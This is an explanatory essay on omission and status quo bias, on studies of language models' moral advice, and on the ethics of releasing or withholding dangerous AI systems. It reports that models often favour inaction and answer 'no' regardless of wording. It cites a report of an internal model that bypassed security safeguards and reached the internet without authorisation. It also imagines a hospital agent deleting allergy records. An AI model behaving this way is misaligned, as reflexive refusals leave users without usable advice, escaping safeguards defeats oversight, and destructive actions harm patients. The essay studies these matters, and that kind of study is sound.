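In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. It applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that increasing it and decreasing it would both be bad must think the present level is at least close to the best one, and should be able to explain why.

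Suppose a town councillor opposes raising the bus fare from £2 to £2.50 and also opposes lowering it to £1.50. She may have a good explanation. Perhaps the council has tried both fares, or any change would mean replacing every ticket machine. If she has no explanation, it would be quite a coincidence if the best fare were the one the town already charges.

Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in whether people should use technology to become more intelligent. They added a second test for people who object that any change would be disruptive or risky. Imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and we cancel out the effect with a safe, permanent treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless we prevent it. Few people would want to prevent it. Bostrom and Ord think that someone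 who would allow this increase but opposes the same increase today is probably biased towards the status quo.

Omission bias is an alternative explanation. Someone who simply prefers inaction will refuse the treatment today and also refuse to prevent the later increase. In *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron separated omission bias from status quo bias by using stories in which things would change unless someone acted. People still preferred inaction, so in this experiment, at least, they seem to have been more attached to doing nothing than to keeping things as they were.

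The reversal test doesn't work for a choice such as whether to cancel a transfer, because that choice has no opposite direction. Swapping the default works for almost any choice between acting and not acting, so it is usually the better test for omission bias.

### Advice from language models

Many people now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the advice of several models with the answers of a representative sample of 285 Americans, and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and the 13 moral dilemmas included whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases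 in AI's moral advice*).

In a second experiment, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" has given no usable advice. The models showed both biases again in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

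Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text did not show the biases strongly, but the version with further training as a chatbot did. Further training doesn't always produce the biases, since a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not show them strongly either. They conclude that training models to be chatbots probably introduces the biases, but they compared versions of only one model, so other companies' models might have acquired them differently.

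Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the researchers changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A single answer to a single wording is therefore poor evidence of what a model favours.

#### The OMIT study

Lee and colleagues built a larger test called OMIT, with 218 pairs of cases like the debt case. They started with 680 difficult moral choices from an earlier collection and used a language model to write two versions of each, with the default swapped. Another model then answered every pair five times, as a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist. The researchers kept a pair only if one of these characters favoured the same outcome in both versions and another favoured the opposite outcome in both.

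The researchers then tested eight models without assigning them a character, and later added five more. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose inaction twice, action twice, or the same outcome twice. Where a model's size matters to the comparison, the table also gives its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome twice |
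|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| *Added later:* Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
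| *Added later:* DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| *Added later:* GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |
| *Added later:* Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| *Added later:* GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |

The larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models were less likely than the smaller ones to choose inaction both times in a pair. Size may not be the cause, since the models may also differ in their training. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction both times least often of the original eight models, but it chose *action* both times in nearly a quarter of the pairs. Its answers were less consistent overall than those of the larger Llama model, which chose inaction both times in more of the pairs.

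These rates come from unusually hard cases. Across the original eight models, the average rate of choosing inaction twice was 30% for the pairs that Lee and colleagues kept and about 12% for those they left out. None of the thirteen models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better or worse.

In OMIT, inaction is always the "no" answer, whether the question is about starting the repayment or cancelling the transfer. A model that tends to say "no" to everything will therefore appear to favour inaction, and Cheung and colleagues' results give reason to take this weakness seriously. Some of the omission bias in the table may be a preference for the word "no". Asking whether to let the transfer go through, so that "yes" means inaction, would help to separate that preference from omission bias.

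#### Prompts that change the answers

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the original eight models to think before giving a final answer. These are the average percentages:

| Instruction | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
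| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Answer, imagine the default swapped, then answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Thinking step by step roughly halved the rate of choosing inaction in both versions of a dilemma. In one dilemma, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients. In the first version, the doctor must decide whether to report the colleague, and in the second, whether to withdraw a report that is about to be submitted. When the larger Llama model answered directly, it chose to do neither. After reasoning about the patients, it still chose not to report the colleague but chose to withdraw the report, so the patients kept their medicine in both versions.

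But only about half of the average improvement came from more consistent answers. The rest came from models choosing action twice, which is just as inconsistent as choosing inaction twice. When the larger Llama model had to state a principle first, its rate of choosing inaction twice fell from 11.0% to 1.4%, but its rate of choosing the same outcome both times also fell, from 84.4% to 79.2% of pairs.

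Moral reasoning did not reliably prevent this. Lee and colleagues examined 517 instances in which a model had chosen inaction twice and then answered again after thinking step by step. On the second attempt, the model chose the same outcome twice in 270 instances, inaction twice in 174 and action twice in 73. The models mentioned principles or duties in about 61% of the instances where they now chose the same outcome twice, and in about 62% of those where they now chose action twice.

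Imagining the swapped default made things much worse, which may seem surprising because the researchers were using that same test. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already given a tentative answer uses its reasoning to defend it. This might not be true of people, but anyone trying the test would be sensible to write out both versions, and decide what matters in them, before answering either.

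### Whether favouring inaction is an error

Spranca and colleagues called the pattern a bias because they assumed that an act and an omission are morally equal if the intentions and results are the same. People who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it reject that assumption, and they can choose inaction in both versions of a case without being inconsistent.

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you could turn it towards four others. Someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die will not turn it. If the trolley is heading for the four and could be turned towards the five, the same person will again not turn it. Both answers follow from the same principle, even though five people die in the first case and four in the second.

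Suppose a person counts each death they cause as equal to k deaths they allow, where k is at least 1. One option leads to m deaths and the other to a larger number, n. If inaction leads to the n deaths, the person will act only if km is less than n. If inaction leads to the m deaths, they will never act. They will choose inaction in both cases whenever n/m is no greater than k. In the trolley case n/m is 5/4, so anyone whose k is 1.25 or more will leave the trolley alone both times. An act-consequentialist, whose k is 1, will always choose the outcome with fewer deaths.

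For the vaccine, the same calculation gives a k of about 1.8, since the average limit was 5.5 deaths when the flu would kill 10. That is small compared with the k of at least 5 needed to judge that one may not drive over one person to save five. Defenders of the distinction can therefore say that many of Ritov and Baron's participants made no mistake.

The effect of the chemical in the children's bodies is harder to defend. The average limit of 3.2 in that version corresponds to a k of about 3.1. Yet the vaccine would kill as many children as before, and the parents know no more about their own child. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, it should be equally worse in both versions. The experiments also found a preference for inaction when participants imagined being the patient. A rule against harming *other people* gives patients little reason to prefer a 20% risk of brain damage to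 a 15% risk. The debt case is similar, since the main moral consideration is a promise, not whether someone does or allows harm.

In Ritov and Baron's more general argument, you must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance will determine who they are. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. They thought the reply that killing just seems worse begged the question, because the dispute is about whether that intuition is reliable. This is a fair challenge, but their own conclusion also depends on a moral judgment, that it is right to do whatever improves everyone's chances. Kamm's example of an ambulance that makes everyone safer but sometimes runs people over is meant to cast doubt on that judgment.

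Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better. A pair of "no" answers is best treated as a reason to ask the person for an explanation. If they can give a principle that they also apply in other cases, the answers may be reasonable.

#### The argument from framing effects

Some critics of the distinction draw on a different kind of experiment. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants considered a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% preferred the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 is the same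 as letting 400 die.

Psychologists call this a framing effect, because describing the same options differently changes the answer. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles, found an average effect of d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discuss how this might undermine the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Killing a healthy person looks like a loss, while failing to save a dying one looks like a missed gain. If that is why killing seems worse, we may not need a moral distinction to explain the intuition. And if a change of wording can turn a loss into a missed gain, the intuition may not be reliable.

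Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill anyone without protection. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, and you will be too late unless you drive over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Death would be a loss for any of the six, but it still seems wrong to drive over the one, so aversion to loss does not explain the judgment.

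Kamm also denies that wording affects whether someone does or allows harm. She thinks it depends on what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, except when something else would have been enough to cause the same harm, such as a second assassin waiting to shoot. This fits the difference between the two kinds of experiment. "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same option, so no moral principle can justify preferring it under only one description. Scheduling a transfer changes what will happen if you do nothing, and that could matter morally.

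Colombo objects that Kamm's test depends on already accepting a particular account of doing and allowing. Bennett, for one, would count all the ways the agent could have moved. But Colombo doesn't think we should therefore distrust our intuitions about the distinction altogether, since they may be unreliable in borderline cases but trustworthy in clear ones.

In later work, Colombo suggests that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for recognising when people are especially responsible for a harm, and that it works well in ordinary cases but less well in strange or vaguely described ones. Spranca and colleagues also thought people were applying a useful rule where it doesn't belong, but they believed it failed whenever the intentions and results were equal, even in ordinary cases such as keeping quiet about a salad dressing.

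Another difficulty is that people's moral views can affect what they call doing harm. Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral judgment of behaviour influenced whether they classed it as doing or allowing. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues reported something similar in 2020 for end-of-life decisions. Someone who says that switching off a ventilator is wrong because it is killing may therefore have called it killing because they had already judged it wrong.

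## Comparing the release of a dangerous system with withholding it

An act-consequentialist in charge of an AI company has to compare the outcomes of everything the company could do with a dangerous model. It usually has more choices than releasing the model or not:

- Open release: the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can copy and run it.
- Restricted access: the company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets only approved customers, such as hospitals, use the model.
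- Staged release: the company starts with a few users and admits more as long as nothing goes seriously wrong.
- Delay: the company keeps testing the model and decides later.
- Withholding: the company never releases the model.

OpenAI had to choose among options like these for its model Astra in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards.

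Withholding a model also carries some risk, because someone may steal the weights or the model may do damage inside the company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

### A worked example

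Suppose, using made-up figures, that open release of a model brings benefits worth 10, such as new medicines, but has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000. The expected value of release is 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10. If no other company would release a similar model, withholding is worth 0 and is the better choice.

This verdict depends heavily on the 2% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 1%, the two options are equally good, and if it is 0.5%, release is worth 5. Nobody can estimate such a chance by counting past catastrophes, so two careful experts could easily differ by this much. They would then disagree about releasing the model even if they had the same values.

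A third option, such as restricted access, may be better than either publishing the weights or withholding them. Suppose restricted access brings benefits worth 4 and has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe. Its expected value is then 4 − 1 = 3. A company that only asked whether to publish the weights would overlook this option. To keep the next calculations simple, assume that the company can't offer restricted access.

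### When a rival would release anyway

Now suppose a rival is building a similar model with weaker safeguards. The rival's version would also bring benefits worth 10, but it has a 3.2% chance of causing the catastrophe, so it is worth 10 − 32 = −22. If the company withholds its own model, there is a 90% chance that the rival will release. Withholding is therefore worth 0.9 × (−22) = −19.8. What others would do in the agent's place if the agent held back is called replacement, and it can reverse the verdict:

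| Effect on the rival | Release | Withhold | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival would release | −10 | 0 | Withhold |
| The company's release stops the rival's | −10 | −19.8 | Release |
| The rival's release is just as likely either way | −29.8 | −19.8 | Withhold |

The company's release therefore has to make the rival's release less likely, and showing that the rival will probably release is not enough. If d is the reduction in the chance that the rival releases, releasing is better than withholding only when 22d is more than 10, so d has to be more than about 0.45. The company would have to cut the rival's chance of releasing from 90% to less than about 45%.

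A company might also make its rivals' releases safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this strategy for Anthropic, the AI company he runs, and calls it a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. Suppose that, in the example, the company's release leads the rival to cut its chance of catastrophe from 3.2% to 2.2%. The rival's version is then worth −12, and releasing is worth −10 + 0.9 × (−12) = −20.8, which is still slightly worse than withholding. If the rival's safeguards became as good as the company's own, releasing would be worth −19, which is slightly better than withholding.

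Amodei acknowledges that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A release can show rivals what is possible and make them hurry, in which case d is negative. A company can publish its safety methods without releasing a dangerous model, so it should count only the influence that depends on the release.

If the rival has already released its model, the company needs to estimate what a second model would add. A poisoner who can already get help from the rival's model may gain little from another one, but the chemists may also gain little. The company therefore can't assume that its model will add little danger and still bring the full benefit of 10.

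#### Agreed restraint

If the company's release would stop the rival's, releasing is better than withholding. But releasing still has a value of −10, while both companies holding back would have a value of 0, so an agreement to hold back would be better than either option.

The company can only seek an agreement, because reaching one also depends on the rival. Suppose the company has to withhold its model during the talks, and that if they fail, it will be too late to stop the rival. If s is the chance of success, seeking an agreement is worth (1 − s) × (−19.8), which is better than −10 when s is more than about one half. If the company could still release in time after the talks failed, it would lose much less by trying.

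*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a limited agreement of this kind, in which leading projects in the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat, and that a strictly enforced global ban might never end. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but he rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

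### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed scientists who justify working on chemical or biological weapons by saying that someone else will do the work if they don't. A consequentialist has to take this argument seriously, because if another scientist would produce the same weapon at the same time, refusing the job prevents no deaths.

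But the argument depends on a forecast, and whoever makes the forecast often stands to gain from believing it. An AI company that wants to release a model has a motive to believe that its rivals are about to do the same. If two companies each release because they expect the other to, both forecasts will come true, even though both might have held back if either had expected the other to.

The argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway also leaves out timing. If a rival needs another six months, software companies could use that time to fix the security flaws that the withheld model would have exposed. The argument also applies to benefits. A company that says a rival would release a similar model six months later can't take credit for every life its own model saves, since the rival's model would have saved many of them.

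Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers lose their entire lunch, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover thought we should still count each bandit's share of the harm. Each took a hundred beans, so each is responsible for the loss of one lunch. Similarly, if ten companies each put slightly more pressure on the others to shorten their safety tests, each may truthfully say it barely changed anything, even if together they have made the tests useless.

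### Waiting when a release cannot be undone

A company that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off, but a company that has published the weights can't get the copies back. Information is therefore more valuable before release than after, because the company can act on bad news only while it still controls the model.

Suppose the 2% chance of catastrophe in the example is the chance that the model has a hidden flaw, which would certainly cause the catastrophe after release. A six-month test would find the flaw nine times in ten and would never raise a false alarm. The delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. If the company tests the model and releases it only if it passes, there are three possible results:

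| Result | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw, so the company releases | 98% | 9 |
| The test finds the flaw, so the company withholds | 1.8% | 0 |
| The test misses the flaw, so the company releases | 0.2% | 9 − 1,000 = −991 |

The expected value of waiting for the test is 0.98 × 9 + 0.002 × (−991), or about 6.8. That is much better than releasing at once (−10) or never releasing (0). Waiting would still be better than never releasing if the delay used up nearly 8 of the 10 units of benefit. But if the company intended to release the model whatever the test found, the test would have no value for this decision.

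Waiting is riskier if a rival might release its own model first. Suppose the company could prevent this by releasing now, and would withhold its own model if the rival released first. On these figures, waiting is still better if the chance of the rival releasing during those six months is below about 58%.

A company can also gather information through a staged release, learning from a small number of users before it admits more. This works best for problems that appear early and do limited damage, such as bad medical advice. It is less useful if a single early user could make a weapon, since shutting down the model afterwards would not destroy the weapon.

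Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about testing with a more detailed model. He assumes that developers repeat a safety test each time they reduce the danger by another fifth, and that the probability of failing the test equals the system's current chance of causing catastrophe. The best plan is to release early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

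### The unilateralist's curse

When several companies could release the same kind of dangerous system, one company's mistake is enough for it to be released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that even if everyone wants only what is best for all, a group whose members each act on their own judgment will go ahead with initiatives more often than it should.

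Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the winner's curse, a similar problem at auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer who alone thinks a system is safe should ask why the others have held back.

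Their restraint can be powerful evidence. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that each of the five has a 90% chance of judging correctly either way. The developer judges it safe, and the other four judge it dangerous. The chance that it is safe is then:

(0.9 × 0.1⁴) / (0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.0014

That is about one in 700. The evidence is much weaker if the others held back for commercial reasons, or if all four relied on the same faulty test. If all five developers would make the same mistake at the same time, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 41% to 10%.

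Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, people in this position should give weight to the group's judgment instead of acting alone. For example, they could vote. If release needed three votes out of five, the chance of wrongly releasing the dangerous system would fall from 41% to about 0.9%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends unilateral action and notes that people sometimes cite the curse, especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something potentially harmful. Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If a system is safe and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one of them will block it is 41%. The case for conformity is strongest when a wrongful release would do far more damage than a wrongful delay, especially if nobody can undo the release.

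The curse also affects the estimate of how likely another developer is to release the system anyway. A developer who correctly sees that a system is dangerous still faces a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will release it. In the earlier example, that chance is too low to justify releasing first, because even a release certain to stop the rival is justified only if the rival's chance of releasing is above 45%.

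### Whether delay costs lives

The main consequentialist argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. Bostrom makes this argument about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his view, building it is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette.

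His simplest calculation considers only people who are alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left on average. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when x is below about 97%.

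That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then supposes that safety work gradually reduces the danger. A person with 40 years left on average has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so another year's wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by about as much. If the danger starts at 20%, his formula gives these delays:

| Share of the remaining danger removed each year | Best delay |
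|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 0.7 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 99% | 0.8 years |

Waiting achieves too little if safety research progresses very slowly, and need only be short if progress is very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

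#### Replies to the argument

The 97% figure depends on the size of the gain in lifespan. If people gained only 20 more years, the same calculation would justify launching only when the risk was below 33%. The calculation also counts a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. When he allows for this caution, the best delays become longer.

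The calculation also leaves out everyone who might be born later. If their lives count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can then be best. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic accused him of "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems" and expected others to quote the paper to argue for acceleration. Bostrom answered that he does not necessarily endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it worth working out what one part of a more complicated moral view implies. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the calculation can't settle what to do.

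Even people who care only about existing lives may want to go slower. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom holds that older people generally have more reason to want an early launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström could accept this and still want a delay if he thinks the danger is high and more time would reduce it substantially.

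The surgery comparison is also misleading because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. Binder (2021) found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risk. A company's leaders may therefore favour launching earlier than is best for everyone.

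The lives lost by delaying an ordinary dangerous model are only those that earlier access to it would have saved, so the figure of 170,000 deaths a day does not measure the harm of the delay. A six-week delay would coincide with about 7 million deaths, but most of those people would have died even if the company had released the model on time. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

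### How companies treat risks from their rivals

The largest AI companies have written safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This promise did not depend on what rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

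Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current in early December. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

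*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The earlier promise was therefore less binding than it sounded. But a company that wants to drop a promise has to explain itself publicly, which puts some pressure on it not to.

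Anthropic's current policy has special rules for what it calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its models are relatively less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when the danger from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models are dangerous in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total danger.

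These rules make it harder to use a rival as a casual excuse. But none explicitly requires Anthropic to estimate how its own release would affect its rivals, the factor that decided the worked example. The word "unavoidably" also matters, because a rival's release is not unavoidable if Anthropic's restraint would make it less likely.

Anthropic makes some firm commitments about its most capable models, those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has a clear lead, it must have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this." If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where the temptation to release is greatest. In other cases, Anthropic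 says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

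The condition about overall risk matters most. In the worked example, the company's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 3.2% chance. If both models are available and their dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%, so being safer than a reckless rival is not enough to justify a release.

Google DeepMind took a less specific position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its protections to the whole industry and said they would work for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. This recognises the need for collective action, but a company that makes its restraint depend on everyone else's gives its rivals a reason to doubt that it will hold back.

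Companies sometimes hold back without an agreement. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends naturally when competitors catch up. He also thinks any company's lead is only a few months, which limits how long such a pause can last.

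## Whether releasing a dangerous system counts as doing harm

A maximizer can judge a release by comparing its outcome with the outcomes of the company's other options. Someone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it also needs to know which one the release would be, and this isn't always obvious. For example, if a poisoner kills someone with a toxin made using the company's model, the company has contributed to the death but hasn't poisoned anyone itself.

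### Four ways of being involved in a harm

Philippa Foot distinguished four ways in which a person can be involved in a sequence of events that leads to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, and a rolling boulder can illustrate each one:

- Initiating: you push the boulder down a slope towards someone.
- Sustaining: the boulder is slowing down, and you give it another push.
- Enabling: you kick away a rock that would have stopped it.
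- Forbearing to prevent: you could put a rock in its path, but you don't.

Foot counted the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing it. She was not writing about AI, and her types fit some AI cases better than others.

Suppose a company releases an AI agent to tidy a hospital's files. The agent deletes the allergy records, and a patient dies after taking the wrong drug. No human chose the deletion, so the company seems to have initiated the sequence that led to the death. If the company learns what the agent is doing and renews the hospital's licence anyway, it also sustains that sequence.

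Misuse is harder to classify. If the poisoner had already bought the ingredients and lacked only the recipe, the company removed a barrier by providing it. That would be enabling, which Foot treats as a way of allowing harm. But if the model suggested poisoning to someone who had never considered it, no sequence of events was under way for the company to enable, and it looks more as if the company helped to start one.

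A company that withholds a model which would have found a treatment forbears to prevent deaths from the disease. This is the easiest case.

Finally, suppose a hospital relies on a model to spot strokes on brain scans, and the company switches it off. On Foot's account, the company removes a barrier and so only allows the deaths that follow. That sounds right if the company gave a year's notice, but less so if it gave none.

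### Removing a safety net

Philosophers have used examples with safety nets to argue about cases like the stroke model. In one, someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net underneath and runs off to help others. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away. Most people would say the enemy kills the jumper.

Jeff McMahan contrasts this with a case in which your accountant, because of a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of your income to save lives in a remote village. If you phone and stop him, you have also removed something that would have saved people, but you seem only to have let them die.

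Quinn and Bennett count all such removals as doing harm. Samuel Rickless counts them as allowing harm, and thinks the enemy's malice misleads us about the net case. In his view, a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would merely let the first person die. Jonathan Schaffer's point about guns is a problem for any simple version of this view. In many guns, pulling the trigger works by removing a barrier, and shooting someone plainly isn't just allowing them to die.

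McMahan thinks the answer depends on three factors: whether the person who removes the protection also provided it, whether it can continue without anything more from that person, and whether it is already working. Removing it counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided it and it either needs more from the remover or is not yet working. McMahan did not apply these factors to AI, but they give definite answers:

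| Who removes what | Provided by the remover? | Continues without the remover? | Already working? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company switches off a stroke model that runs on its own servers | Yes | No | Yes | Allows harm |
| A company cancels the launch of the stroke model | Yes | No | No | Allows harm |
| A company remotely disables copies that hospitals own and run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does harm |
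| A hacker switches off the stroke model | No | Yes | Yes | Does harm |
| A user strips the safeguards from a published model | No | Yes | Yes | Does harm |

More surprisingly, the factors imply that a company that removes the safeguards from a model on its own servers merely allows whatever poisoners then do with the model, because the company provided the safeguards and has to keep running them. But the safeguards were holding back a danger that the company had created.

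The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem, in which an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck and someone pulls the lever. If the person pulling the lever owns the trapdoor, McMahan's factors may imply that they only let the man die. Rickless has a good answer, which is that nothing was threatening the man before, so pulling the lever starts a new sequence. A company that removes its own safeguards also seems to start a new sequence, at least where the poisoners could have done nothing without its model.

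McMahan has a different answer. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (Persson and Savulescu 2005) quotes an early version of his principle, which applies only if the agent did not cause the victim's need for protection. He later dropped this condition, and now holds that if you infect someone, treat them and then stop the treatment, stopping it is letting die, but you may still have killed them by infecting them. On this view, if people die because a company removes its safeguards, removing them is letting die, but the company's earlier release of the system may then count as killing.

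Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan's second factor is partly moral. He counts aid as needing more from the provider whenever it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even if the provider has nothing further to do. They suspect that he classes withdrawing such aid as letting die because he already thinks it is permissible. On their own analysis, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you been unable to make any decision. The deaths from switching off the stroke model would not have happened if the company had been unable to decide, so on this analysis the company causes them.

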